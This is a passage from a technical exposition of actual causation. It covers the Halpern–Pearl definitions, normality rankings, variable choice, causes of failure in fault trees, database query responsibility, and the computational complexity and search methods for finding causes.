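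The repair works, but adding a variable in the same way could also keep an arsonist's match from counting as a cause. In the dry forest, let K be 1 if the match burns the forest when there is no lightning, so that K = MD ∧ ¬L and FF = L ∨ K. This model gives the same result as before for every combination of match and lightning. But K is actually 0, and if we hold it at 0 and remove the lightning, the forest doesn't burn. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is not part of any cause. If we swapped MD and L in these equations, the match would be the only cause.

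N and K play the same role in the equations, but an antidote really does need poison to work on, whereas a match still burns trees when lightning has struck nearby. Someone who could only experiment with the match and the lightning, and see whether the forest burned, would never discover that K was wrong. Halpern says that modellers must justify their variables by how well they capture the intent of the story, and leaves much to their judgement.

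### Ranking situations by normality

The second repair keeps the variables and restricts the witnesses. Hall and Hitchcock both proposed in 2007 that a definition should take account of default behaviour, and Halpern added this idea to the Halpern–Pearl definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional that led to it rather than something routine. Someone who leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually bad traffic blames the traffic, though leaving ten minutes earlier would also have helped.

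We rank "worlds" by how normal they are. A world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. A witness counts only if its world is at least as normal as the actual one.

Halpern and Hitchcock first ranked worlds by normality with numbers, using 0 for the most normal. In the antidote case, they gave 0 to a world with neither poison nor antidote, 1 to a world with one of them and 2 to a world with both. They concluded that the antidote was not a cause, but this doesn't follow from their ranks. The actual world, with only antidote, and the witness, with only poison, both have rank 1. The witness is therefore as normal as the actual world, so the rule allows it.

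Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, avoid the tie by letting some worlds be incomparable. Normally nobody puts poison or antidote in coffee. The witness is more normal than the actual world in having no antidote but less normal in having poison. Neither world ranks above the other, and they aren't equally normal, so the witness doesn't count. The modified definition needs the same witness for its joint cause, so the antidote is no longer part of a cause under that definition either. In the dry forest, the witness has neither match nor lightning, which is more normal than having both, so the verdict there stands, and two cases with the same equations can now have different causes.

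Normality also limits how many omissions count as causes. Suppose that a hospital has 100 doctors and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have done it, so the but-for test makes all 100 omissions causes of his staying ill. Halpern and Hitchcock rank the worlds like this:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor assigned, none treats him | 0 |
| One doctor assigned, who treats him | 1 |
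| One doctor assigned, none treats him (what happened) | 2 |
| One doctor assigned, another treats him | 3 |

The witness for the assigned doctor has rank 1, so her omission is a cause. The witness for any other doctor has rank 3, so the other 99 omissions are not causes.

Causes can also be graded by how normal their most normal witnesses are. This grading is meant to explain why people often name one cause when several satisfy a definition.

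### The missing pens

A 2008 experiment by Knobe and Fraser suggests that people judge causes this way. Participants read about a receptionist in a philosophy department who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, as the receptionist has repeatedly reminded them. One morning, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

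Each participant rated one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to +3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. In Halpern and Hitchcock's model of this story, the problem arises only if both take a pen. Both acts are therefore but-for causes with the same role in the equation, and they differ only in whether the policy allows them.

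The effect was smaller when Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment in 2010 with a scale from 1 to 7. The professor averaged 4.05 and the assistant 2.51. The difference was statistically significant, but the professor's average was close to the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants were on average neutral about whether the professor caused the problem. When the story allowed professors to take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53. The assistant did the same thing in both stories, so people seem to judge each candidate partly by comparison with the others, as graded causation predicts.

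These results concern how people use the word "cause", and an investigator may have reasons to use it differently. Hitchcock and Knobe defend the ordinary use, arguing that it picks out suitable targets for correction. For example, it makes sense to tell the professor, but not the assistant, to stop taking pens. This works only if we can identify the norm before we ask about causes. As Halpern and Hitchcock point out, a rule like "don't cause problems" wouldn't help, because we can't tell who broke it until we know who caused the problem.

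### How free is the ranking?

The verdict can depend on the details of the normality ranking. In the harder version of the antidote case, an accomplice adds poison only because the antidote is there. The witness removes the antidote and keeps the poison. If adding either substance is abnormal, the witness has one abnormal feature and the actual world has two, so the witness counts and the antidote remains a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock get the opposite result by ranking the accomplice's possible policies instead of his act. Never adding poison is the most normal policy, adding it only after the antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least normal. The accomplice's policy is less normal in the witness than in the actual world, so the two worlds are incomparable and the witness doesn't count. The second ranking is sensible, but a modeller who didn't know which answer to expect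 could easily have stopped at the first.

Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeller can prevent any event from counting as a cause by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. But they think rankings are open to rational criticism, because people can appeal to what usually happens, to morality, to the policies of institutions and to how organs or machines are supposed to work. For example, if a seat belt breaks in a crash and the passenger dies, a court could judge the break a cause of the death if the belt was weaker than the legal standard, but would blame the circumstances of the accident if the belt met the standard and broke under extreme force.

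They respond to the complaint that this makes causation subjective by saying that actual causation is "the wrong place to look for objectivity". Their companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), calls the causal model "the objective core of causation". On this view, two people can disagree about what caused an accident even if they agree about what every possible intervention would have done.

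### Rules for choosing variables

The rules that Halpern and Hitchcock propose for variables are firmer than anything they offer for rankings, because a model that breaks them fails in ways we can point to:

- Two variables should not stand for logically related events. If one is "Martha says hello" and another is "Martha says hello loudly", it makes no sense to set the first to 0 and the second to 1.
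- The values of a single variable should exclude each other. Suppose that H = 1 means that Suzy's rock hits and H = 0 means that Billy's does. The model then can't represent both rocks hitting or neither, and the shattering doesn't depend on Suzy's throw under any contingency.
- A variable needs enough values. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant when their orders conflict, the model needs a value for "some other order" as well as for "march" and "no order".
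- The outcome should make sense for every value of the cause. If D records whether Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday or lives on, it has no value for a Jones who was never born, so the model can't make his birth a cause of his death.
- Different times need different variables. A camper will go to the forest in June unless it burns in May, and if he goes, his campfire will burn it down. With a single variable for "forest fire", the trip would prevent itself.

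The first rule affects the switch, which the modified definition counts as a cause if each route has its own variable. A train can't be on two tracks at once, so Halpern and Hitchcock would replace the variables for where the train is with variables for whether each track is blocked. Suppose the engineer sends the train right and both tracks are clear. If we send it left instead, it still arrives, and we can freeze the left track only at its actual value, which is clear. So the engineer's choice is no longer a cause under the modified definition, but it is still part of one, because changing the choice and blocking the left track would together stop the train. Replacing the variables is harder to justify for the router, since two copies of a language model can both answer the same question.

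### Adding variables without end

None of these rules determines when a model has enough variables. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more and checking whether the verdict settles. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model. If it doesn't, a lawyer should be able to object to any one model in the series. They expect a new variable to change the verdict only if it creates a new path to the outcome. A variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire doesn't create one, but SH and BH in the bottle story do, because they add a path from Suzy's throw through both hits.

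Halpern later proved that the verdict can keep changing without end as we add variables, even if the additions preserve every relation among the old ones. For example, in a model without an assassin, the antidote plays no causal role in the man's survival. If we add an assassin who could have poisoned the coffee but didn't, the antidote becomes a cause under the updated definition. If we then add the variable for neutralising his poison, it stops being one. Adding a second assassin who also refrained makes it a cause again, and so on. Under the modified definition, the antidote alternates in the same way between being part of a cause and having no causal role.

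Normality stops the alternation if we assume that a world in which a new variable departs from its actual behaviour is never as normal as the actual world. Adding variables then can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause, and no cause, single or joint, can stop being a cause and later become one again. Halpern admits that this assumption is strong but thinks it is often reasonable, because the things we leave out of a story usually behave as expected. It seems least safe for failures, where investigators often add a variable because they have found something abnormal, such as an alarm that somebody had disconnected.

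In *A model-invariant theory of causation*, Gallow (2021) proposes a definition whose verdicts don't change when we remove an inessential variable from a model. In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, he starts from the idea that one event produces another if an uninterrupted process carries non-inertial states, meaning departures from default behaviour, from the first to the second. Verdicts about production depend on which inessential variables we include, so he generalises production to a relation that avoids this dependence. On the resulting account, a cause transmits deviant (non-default) behaviour to its effect.

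Andreas and Günther describe Gallow's theory as the strongest competitor to their own and perhaps the current culmination of the counterfactual approach. But its guarantee covers only inessential variables, so two investigators could still disagree because one had omitted an essential variable. They would also have to agree on which behaviour is deviant, which is close to the question that the normality rankings left open.

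### The sceptics

Clark Glymour and colleagues objected in 2010 to testing definitions by intuitions about small examples. The number of possible examples supports their objection. Two yes-or-no variables can determine a third in 16 ways, and five can determine a sixth in more than four billion. The standard examples use a handful of these ways, built mostly from "and", "or" and "not", so a definition that gives the right verdict on the bottle example could still give the wrong one on a larger model. Some of the group's counterexamples involve voting, and Halpern and Hitchcock conceded in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that their account did not yet deal with those.

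Rosenberg and Glymour, in *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, think better of the modified definition than of his additions to it. They think it works well for machines, where there is a fact about which component failed and what replacing it would do. Their example of the gang leader and his follower has the same equations as a machine in which one component sticks and forces a second into the same state, when either alone would spoil the output. Under the modified definition, only the first component counts as a cause, and it is the one to replace. They reject the same verdict for the gang because the follower, who shot the victim, would not count as a cause.

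Halpern's critics mainly object that he responds to counterexamples with one version of normality after another, and that these versions give wrong verdicts in cases the plain definition got right. The witness for Suzy's throw is a world in which she doesn't throw and Billy, who never misses, throws but doesn't hit. If that world is abnormal, her throw no longer counts as a cause, but the two throws together do. Halpern replies that the world "does not seem so abnormal", but his critics think he is assuming whatever his theory needs.

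Under the same rule, a gardener who always waters her plants doesn't cause them to survive, because neglecting them would be less normal. Halpern uses graded causation here, since a world without her watering is still more normal than one without sunlight. In another example, he measures how far each witness departs from what happened. Two people each set a switch, the second copies the first, and a lamp lights because the settings match. He wants only the second person's choice to be a cause. Changing it takes one intervention, whereas changing the first person's choice while holding the second's fixed takes two. Rosenberg and Glymour object that freezing a variable, the central idea of the modified definition, now counts against a witness. In the bottle example, stopping Suzy's throw and freezing Billy's miss takes two interventions, as does stopping both throws, so counting interventions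 gives no reason to favour Suzy.

Halpern and Hitchcock had already answered the general objection that their verdicts depend on the modeller. *Graded Causation and Defaults* says that the formalism can't settle which model is right, but it lets people describe exactly how their models differ. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes has to defend a choice of variables, and the other side can challenge that choice. Sometimes the application limits the choice. Halpern mentions work by Beer and colleagues on explaining software errors, where the program's specification determines the variables.

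This answer works well for the bottle and the antidote, where the dispute becomes whose rock hit or whether a reaction took place, and evidence can settle that. It is less convincing for normality, because two people could agree on every fact and every written policy and still rank the worlds differently. It doesn't help with the gang, because Halpern and his critics accept the same two equations for that case and still disagree about whether the follower's shot was a cause.

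## Causes of failure in fault trees

Rosenberg and Glymour think the modified definition works well for machines, and engineers already have a standard model of how machines fail, the fault tree. It starts from component faults, such as a dead battery or a jammed valve, and connects them through gates up to the failure of the whole system. An OR gate fails if at least one of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do. Engineers mostly use fault trees to find out what could go wrong, but in *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) use them to ask why something has gone wrong. They treat each tree as a structural causal model and work out what counts as a cause in it under each of the three Halpern–Pearl definitions.

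Suppose that a website goes down if its network link fails, or if the mains power fails and the backup generator doesn't start. Let A be 1 if the link fails, B if the mains power fails, C if the generator doesn't start and F if the site goes down:

- F = A ∨ (B ∧ C)

A cut set is a set of faults large enough to make the whole system fail. {A, B} is a cut set here, but B is unnecessary. A minimal cut set has no unnecessary members, and this site has two minimal cut sets, {A} and {B, C}. The system fails exactly when at least one minimal cut set is completed, meaning that all of its faults are present.

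Adding a fault never makes a failed system of this kind work again. Engineers call such a system coherent, and mathematicians call its equations monotone. A component that worked is therefore never a cause of the failure, because changing it could only add a fault.

In a fault tree, the modified definition also doesn't need to hold any variables at their actual values. When some components are repaired, holding other variables fixed can only keep something failed that would otherwise have recovered. So if repairing a set of faults prevents the failure with some variables held fixed, it also prevents the failure with none held fixed. Repairing everything in a cause under the modified definition would therefore have prevented the failure, whereas stopping Suzy's throw would not have saved the bottle, even though her throw was a cause.

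### From cut sets to causes

The definitions are easiest to compare in a flat model, which has variables only for the component faults and the system failure, with none for the gates in between. The minimal cut sets then determine every verdict:

| Test | What counts as a cause |
|---|---|
| But-for | a fault in every completed minimal cut set |
| Modified | a minimal set of faults whose repair breaks every completed minimal cut set |
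| Updated | a fault in at least one completed minimal cut set |
| Original | a fault that is present and belongs to any minimal cut set, completed or not |

The first two rows follow directly from the definitions. The system still fails after a repair if any minimal cut set is still complete, so repairing one fault prevents the failure only if that fault belongs to every complete minimal cut set. Otherwise, we need to repair a set of faults that includes at least one from each. Such a set is minimal if we can't leave any member out, even if another set has fewer members. For example, if F = (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) and all three faults are present, then {A} and {B, C} are both causes under the modified definition.

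Under the updated definition, every fault x in a completed minimal cut set K is a cause. As the contingency, we repair every fault outside K. The system still fails, because K is complete, but it recovers if we also repair x, because K is minimal and its remaining faults are not enough to cause the failure. The system also keeps failing when we apply only part of the contingency, as the updated guard requires, because no part of the contingency repairs a fault in K.

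The reverse also holds. Suppose x passes the updated test under some contingency, which may repair some components and break others. The guard requires that the system still fail when we apply only the repairs. If we also repair x, the system must recover, because it recovers even with the breakages added. The faults left after the contingency's repairs therefore contain a completed minimal cut set that includes x.

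In a fault tree, every cause under the updated definition has only one member. In other models a cause can have several, as Halpern showed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*. If repairing several faults under a contingency ends the failure, we can repair them one at a time until the system recovers. The last fault repaired passes the test by itself, with the earlier repairs added to the contingency. Caltais and colleagues prove this result for every fault tree, flat or not.

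We now compare the updated and modified definitions. Suppose x is a fault in a completed minimal cut set K. If we repair x and every present fault outside K, the system recovers, because no other minimal cut set fits inside K. We then drop repairs from this list until every remaining one is needed. The repair of x must stay, because x is the only fault on the list that belongs to K, and K would still be complete without that repair. So x is part of a cause under the modified definition. Conversely, every member of such a cause belongs to some completed minimal cut set, since otherwise we could have dropped its repair.

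The updated and modified definitions therefore identify the same individual faults and differ only in how they group them. Wright's NESS test also identifies these faults, because each fault in a completed minimal cut set is a necessary element of a set of facts that was sufficient for the failure.

The original definition can add causes to the list because its guard does not check some parts of the contingency. If only one component of a cut set actually failed, we can choose a contingency that breaks the others and repairs everything outside the set, so that the system's failure depends on that one fault. The definition then counts the fault as a cause, just as it counted the loaded gun that nobody fired.

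### When all three faults are present

Suppose that the website's link, mains power and generator have all failed. Both minimal cut sets are complete, and we can try every combination of one or two repairs:

| Repaired | F | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B and C are still present |
| B | 1 | A is still present |
| C | 1 | A is still present |
| A and B | 0 | only C is left |
| A and C | 0 | only B is left |
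| B and C | 1 | A is still present |

There is no but-for cause. Under the modified definition, the causes are {A, B} and {A, C}. Under the updated definition, A, B and C are each causes, and the original definition gives the same result because every minimal cut set is complete.

The pair {B, C} is a minimal cut set but not a cause. A cut set is a set of faults that is enough to bring the system down, while a cause under the modified definition is a set of faults whose repair would have been enough to keep it up. Caltais and colleagues prove a general theorem that gives the same two pairs as the table, but their worked example names the pair corresponding to {B, C}. This must be a mistake, since the third fault in their example is enough by itself to make the system fail.

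Reliability engineers already use a closely related notion, the path set, which is a set of components that keeps the system running as long as all of them work, whatever the others do. Caltais and colleagues show that if we delete everything in the tree that did not fail, the minimal path sets of what remains are the causes under the modified definition. An engineer can find these causes with existing software by swapping the AND and OR gates and looking for minimal cut sets.

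The equation for the website is the same as the one for the two assassins and the bystander who fails to step in front of a bullet. Many people deny that the bystander's inaction caused the death. Calling the generator a cause of the outage seems less strange, because a generator that doesn't start needs repair even if the site would have gone down anyway.

An engineer repairing the site learns more from the grouping than from the list. The updated definition identifies three components to inspect, but it doesn't show that the site would have stayed down if only the link had been fixed, or if the mains and the generator had been fixed but not the link.

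### Responsibility and database queries

The groups also determine each fault's degree of responsibility, which is Chockler and Halpern's measure of how much a cause contributed. It equals 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things we must change before the cause becomes a but-for cause. In a flat fault tree, under the modified definition, k + 1 is the size of the smallest cause that contains the fault. Each of the three faults in the website example therefore has responsibility 1/2. In the earlier example with cut sets {A, B} and {A, C}, A has responsibility 1, while B and C have 1/2 each.

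Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) apply the measure to databases in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. They study queries that return an answer when certain rows are present together. Adding a row never removes an answer, so rows behave like component faults and the answer like the system failure. For an unexpected answer, they allow only contingencies that delete rows. They prove that a row is a cause if and only if it belongs to a minimal combination of rows that produces the answer. This condition matches the third row of the table of tests.

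In one example, a user who knows Tim Burton's dark fantasy films asks a movie database for the genres of films directed by anyone called Burton and is surprised to see "Musical". The causes of this answer include three directors called Burton and six films. *Sweeney Todd*, the only musical by Tim Burton, has responsibility 1/3, because the answer depends on it once we delete the other two directors, David and Humphrey. Under the modified definition, the rows for *Sweeney Todd*, David and Humphrey are together a cause. *Manon Lescaut*, which Humphrey Burton directed, has responsibility of only 1/5, because we have to delete David, Tim and two other films before the answer depends on it. This low rank is useful because the user learns more from the fact that Humphrey shares Tim's surname than from any one of Humphrey's films.

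### Adding the gates

A flat model leaves out the intermediate stages of a failure. If we include them as variables, we can intervene on them, and this may change which events count as causes of the failure.

Sometimes this is an improvement. If the link and the mains power fail but the generator starts, the flat model has the same structure as the loaded-gun example, and the original definition wrongly counts the mains failure as a cause. Adding a variable H for the servers losing power, with H = B ∧ C and F = A ∨ H, corrects this error, just as adding a variable for the bullet did in the gun example.

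Caltais and colleagues show that the original and updated definitions agree if every component and gate feeds only one gate. A component fault is then a cause under either definition exactly if it belongs to a completed minimal cut set. They show that both results also hold, even with shared components, if the tree consists of one AND gate for each minimal cut set and an OR gate at the top. In other trees, the original definition can count faults from incomplete cut sets as causes.

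For example, suppose the site runs on two servers that both need the network link, one powered by the mains and the other by the generator. The first server is unavailable if the link or the mains fails (A ∨ B), the second if the link or the generator fails (A ∨ C), and the site goes down if both servers are unavailable. These equations give the same result as F = A ∨ (B ∧ C) for every combination of faults. Suppose again that only the link and the mains have failed. Under the original definition, the mains failure is a cause of the outage, because the definition allows a contingency in which the link works but the second server is still unavailable. The updated definition does not allow this contingency, because repairing the link alone brings the second server back.

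The updated definition also has trouble with shared components. Suppose that a data centre shuts down if its cooling stops, or if the mains power fails and the generator doesn't start. The cooling runs only on mains power. Let X be 1 if the mains power fails, G if the cooling stops, Y if the generator doesn't start and D if the centre shuts down:

- G = X
- D = G ∨ (X ∧ Y)

All four variables are 1. The generator makes no difference to whether the centre shuts down, because a power failure stops the cooling anyway. The only minimal cut set is {X}, and the power failure is a but-for cause. So if causes are restricted to component faults, the modified definition gives {X} as the only cause.

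The result changes if a cause can include gates. Restoring the cooling alone leaves the centre without power, and starting the generator alone leaves it without cooling. But setting both G and Y to 0 while X stays at 1 gives D = 0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0) = 0, so {G, Y} is a cause under the modified definition. Under the updated and original definitions, Y is a cause by itself, because the shutdown depends on the generator once the cooling works.

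Whether the generator should count as a cause depends on which changes are possible. An operator who could have prevented the power failure didn't need the generator, but one who can't control the mains needs to know both that the cooling was on the wrong supply and that the generator was faulty, because fixing only one would not protect the centre from the next power failure. If we leave G out and write D = X ∨ (X ∧ Y), the generator is not a cause under any of the three definitions, even though the new equation predicts the same shutdowns.

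Caltais and colleagues call this sensitivity "a feature, not a bug". In a causal model, a gate stands for an event that someone could bring about or prevent separately from its inputs. Intervening on the gate can also represent the possibility that the tree omits something, such as another way for the cooling to stop.

They state general rules for deciding when a component fault is a cause in a tree with gates:

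- Under the original definition, there must be a path from the fault to the system failure on which everything has failed. No AND gate and OR gate on the path may share an input.
- Under the updated definition, the system must also still fail after we repair all the inputs of the path's OR gates that are not themselves on the path.
- Under the modified definition, if causes may contain only component faults, the paths don't matter. The causes depend only on which combinations of faults make the system fail.

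If we leave G out, X feeds both the AND gate and the OR gate, so the ban on shared inputs excludes the generator. Caltais and colleagues found paths with such shared inputs in only 10 of the 54 real-world trees in a benchmark.

Under the last rule, the modified definition gives the same causes to any two engineers who agree on the component faults and on what each combination does, however they draw the gates. The definition does not guarantee this in general. Letting gates be causes removes the guarantee but restores the agreement between the definitions. If a component fault passes the updated test, then setting it to 0, along with everything that the contingency sets to 0, prevents the failure. Leaving the fault in place and setting only the rest to 0 does not, because of the updated guard. The fault therefore belongs to some minimal set that prevents the failure when set to 0, and that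 set is a cause under the modified definition. In the data centre, the set is {G, Y}.

Caltais and colleagues suggest testing a set that contains gates by cutting those gates off from their inputs and treating them as components. The method works for {G, Y}, but it can fail when one member of a set affects another. It would count {G, X} as a cause, because once we cut the cooling off from the mains, restoring the mains no longer restores the cooling. In the actual tree, X is a cause by itself, so {G, X} is not minimal. Testing the smaller sets in the actual tree avoids this mistake.

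### Failures that need "not"

Much of this agreement arises because AND and OR gates can't represent a fault that prevents damage. If a fuse blows for no reason just before a surge of current, the motor it protects survives because of a fault. The motor's equation needs a "not", since the motor burns out only if there is a surge and the fuse has not blown.

Ordinary redundancy doesn't need "not". The website's generator fits under an AND gate, as would a monitor that must miss an error before the error can do harm. A backup that would itself do the damage does need "not". The standby agent deletes the database only if the first agent does not, so stopping the first agent sets off the second. Blocking and switching need "not" for similar reasons. The antidote stops the poison from acting, and a question that the router sends to one copy of the model does not go to the other. A fault tree therefore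 contains neither switches nor preemption, the two patterns that Lee and Bareinboim set out to reconcile.

If the variables had more than two values, the updated and modified definitions could differ even without "not". In the polluted river example, more pollutant never saves a fish, but the two definitions can differ about company B if company A could have dumped an intermediate amount.

A fault tree can also describe a case of preemption as if it were overdetermination. Suppose that the website's link fails at two o'clock, and the mains power and generator fail at five past, when the site is already down. If the tree records only which faults occurred, the causes are still {A, B} and {A, C}. To represent the order of events, we can let H be 1 only if the loss of power takes down a site that is still up:

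- H = B ∧ C ∧ ¬A
- F = A ∨ H

H has the same role as Billy's rock hitting the bottle. Its actual value is 0, and if we hold it there and repair the link, the site stays up. The link failure is now a cause by itself, and neither the power failure nor the generator is part of any cause. This better explains what took the site down at two o'clock. But an engineer who relied on it and fixed only the link would still have had an outage five minutes later, as the plain fault tree correctly predicts.

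## The cost of computing actual causes

Checking a cause takes little computation in a fault tree, because its equations contain no "not". To test a set of component faults under the modified definition, we repair all of them and see whether the system recovers. We then leave out one repair at a time and see whether the system fails again, so a set of five faults takes six runs of the model. In other models we also have to find the right variables to hold fixed, and the number of choices doubles with every variable we add to the model.

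If a model has 20 two-valued variables and we want to know whether one event caused the outcome, 18 other variables remain. By the same counting method we used for the bottle story, each has two possibilities under the modified definition, four under the original and six under the updated one.

| Definition | Settings to try | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Modified | 2¹⁸ = 262,144 | a quarter of a second |
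| Original | 4¹⁸, about 69 billion | 19 hours |
| Updated | 6¹⁸, about 102 trillion | 3 years |

The older definitions take so long to check because each candidate contingency requires its own search for a way of resetting variables that would disqualify it. With ten more variables, checking the modified definition takes four and a half minutes, while checking the updated one takes nearly 200 million years.

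These times are for ruling out one event by brute force. To find every cause under the modified definition, including causes that are sets, we can try every combination of changing, freezing or leaving alone each of the 19 variables other than the outcome. There are about 1.2 billion combinations, which take 19 minutes to check. The list of causes can itself be long, as in the 17–2 election.

### How hard the problem is for any method

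A cleverer method might avoid most of these runs. A problem is in the complexity class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that we can check quickly. Deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is in NP, because we can check a proposed witness by running the model once. Halpern proved that this problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, which makes it NP-complete. No known method for NP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

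His proof turns any logic puzzle into a question about causes. Let ψ be a formula in the variables X₁ to Xₙ, and suppose we want values that make it true. We build this model:

- X₀ = U
- Xᵢ = X₀, for each i from 1 to n
- Y = X₀ ∧ ψ

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1. Every other X variable then becomes 1 too, unless we freeze it at 0, so choosing which variables to freeze is the same as choosing values for the puzzle. For example, if ψ says that exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1, freezing only X₁ solves the puzzle, since X₁ stays 0 and X₂ becomes 1. X₀ = 0 is a cause if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

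Under the older definitions, even checking a proposed contingency can require a search, which puts the problem in a harder class, Σ₂ᴾ. If the candidate is a set of events, we also have to show that no smaller set passes. Problems that combine a "yes" question with a "no" question in this way fall in D₁ᴾ if the questions are at the level of NP, and in D₂ᴾ if they are at the level of Σ₂ᴾ. The results for the original definition come from Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), those for the updated definition from Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), and those for the modified definition from Halpern. Each problem in the table is complete for its class.

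| Definition | Any cause | Single event | Single event, two-valued model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | NP |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ | Σ₂ᴾ |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ | NP | NP |

The 2015 simplification therefore removes the inner search, which was already unnecessary under the original definition when variables had only two values. In that case, we can extend any contingency that works until every variable outside it has its actual value when the cause is present. Resetting those variables then changes nothing, so we can skip the inner search. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues describe this as dropping the resets from the definition, but if we did so without first extending the contingency, Billy's throw would count as a cause. Having only two values doesn't make the updated definition easier to check, because we still have to try every subset of the contingency.

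Limiting candidates to single events loses nothing under the original definition, because its minimal causes are always single events. Under the modified definition, the limit makes the check easier but leaves the fire in the dry forest without a cause. We could instead ask whether the match is part of a cause. The obvious method is to find a set containing the match that passes the test, then check that no proper subset of it does, which again nests one search inside another.

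### Handing the check to a SAT solver

NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and good ones handle many large formulas quickly, although some small formulas defeat them. The modified test translates directly into such a formula. We set the candidate to its other value, require that the outcome not happen, and let every other variable either obey its equation or keep its actual value. For Suzy's throw, the formula requires all of the following:

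- ST = 0 and BT = 1
- SH = ST, or SH = 1
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH, or BH = 0
- BS = SH ∨ BH, and BS = 0

The solution is SH = 0 and BH = 0. Billy's rock would have hit if BH had followed its equation, so the witness the solver has found is BH, frozen at 0. To test Billy's throw, we set BT = 0 and ST = 1. Both options for SH then give 1, so the bottle shatters and the formula has no solution.

Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, tested a SAT solver on two-valued models. With 4,000 variables, they got a correct answer to every query in under four seconds, using 1 GB of memory. Their brute-force check was already infeasible at 30 variables, where the solver took a millisecond. The problem is NP-complete, so other models of the same size may take longer. They planned to extend their benchmark to models with other patterns and to causes of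 other sizes.

The solver takes a complete set of equations, a context and a proposed cause, and checks whether the proposed cause is an actual one. It can therefore miss a cause only if nobody proposes it. In 2020 Ibrahim and Pretschner recast the problem as integer linear programming, a standard form of optimisation. Their method finds a smallest cause without needing a candidate, but it still requires two-valued variables and known equations, and it doesn't list the other causes.

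### Approximate search

In *Searching for Actual Causes*, Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) try to find all the causes under the modified definition without needing the equations. Their basic method needs a list of the variables with their possible values and a way to find out what happens under an intervention, such as running a simulator or replaying an AI agent's run with one step changed. The user must also supply a score for how close an intervention came to preventing the outcome.

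The method is a beam search, which keeps only the most promising options at each step:

1. Try changing each variable by itself.
2. If a change prevents the outcome, record it as a cause.
3. Of the interventions that fail, keep the few with the best scores. Their number is the beam size.
4. Extend each of these by changing or freezing one more variable, and test again. Skip any set of changes that contains a cause already found.

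In the bottle story, no single change prevents the bottle from shattering. At the second step, the search can find that stopping Suzy's throw while holding BH at 0 prevents it. Stopping both throws also prevents it, but that set isn't minimal because it contains Suzy's throw.

A wider beam finds more causes but takes more computation. The search misses a cause if every route to it starts with interventions that score badly. It may then wrongly report larger sets containing that cause as minimal. The choice of score matters a good deal. Counting the variables that equal 1 worked well in systems built mostly from "and" and "or", while favouring small departures from what happened made the search worse.

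A second method also uses the graph of which variables depend on which. It searches the parents of the outcome, then replaces the changed variables with their own parents and searches again, keeping the earlier frozen variables in place. In the bottle story, it first finds SH with BH frozen, then finds ST one step back with BH still frozen. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version finds all the causes and nothing else.

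Their main test case, which they took from Ibrahim and Pretschner, has several attackers trying to steal a computer's master key, where an attacker succeeds only if no earlier one has. With ten attackers the equations contain 113 variables, and the backward search found every cause in 1.2 seconds on average. To see what approximation loses, they also drew 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, small enough to find the true causes exhaustively:

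| Search | Models with exactly the right causes | Median runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, no limits | 100% | 1,342 |
| Beam of 256 | 83% | 1,331 |
| Beam of 16 | 68% | 374 |
| Beam of 4 | 59% | 148 |
| Backward search, exact | 100% | 938 |
| Same, one false parent added per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Same, up to one parent missing per variable | 40% | 256 |

The last two rows matter most to an investigator who has to draw the graph from incomplete knowledge. Including doubtful arrows is safer than leaving them out, because a false arrow adds some extra runs, while a missing arrow can hide a cause.

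The methods also work on models whose variables take more than two values and on noisy models, where the same intervention can give different results. They don't work directly on continuous variables. In a noisy model, an intervention counts as preventing the outcome if the outcome occurs in less than a chosen share of runs. Accuracy depends heavily on this threshold. When each variable had a 10% chance of departing from its equation, the search got about 70% of the random models right with a threshold of 30%, but fewer than 40% with a threshold of 15%. The right threshold depends on how noisy the system is, and the method can't determine it on its own.

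### Using the shape of the graph

Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm for their productive definition, which lets us set other variables to values they didn't have. For each path from the candidate to the outcome, an exhaustive search would try every combination of leaving each of the 18 other variables alone or setting it to 0 or 1, which is about 387 million combinations. Their algorithm considers only variables off the path that are ancestors of a variable on it, because setting any others has no effect on the path. It also stores each result to avoid repeating work.

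If no variable has more than k parents and no path is longer than L steps, there are at most roughly kᴸ of these ancestors, however large the model is. Lee and Bareinboim prove that for fixed k and L, the running time grows only with the square of the number of variables. They also show that without such limits, the problem needs only a moderate amount of memory, but they leave open whether it is harder than Σ₂ᴾ, the complexity class for the original definition.

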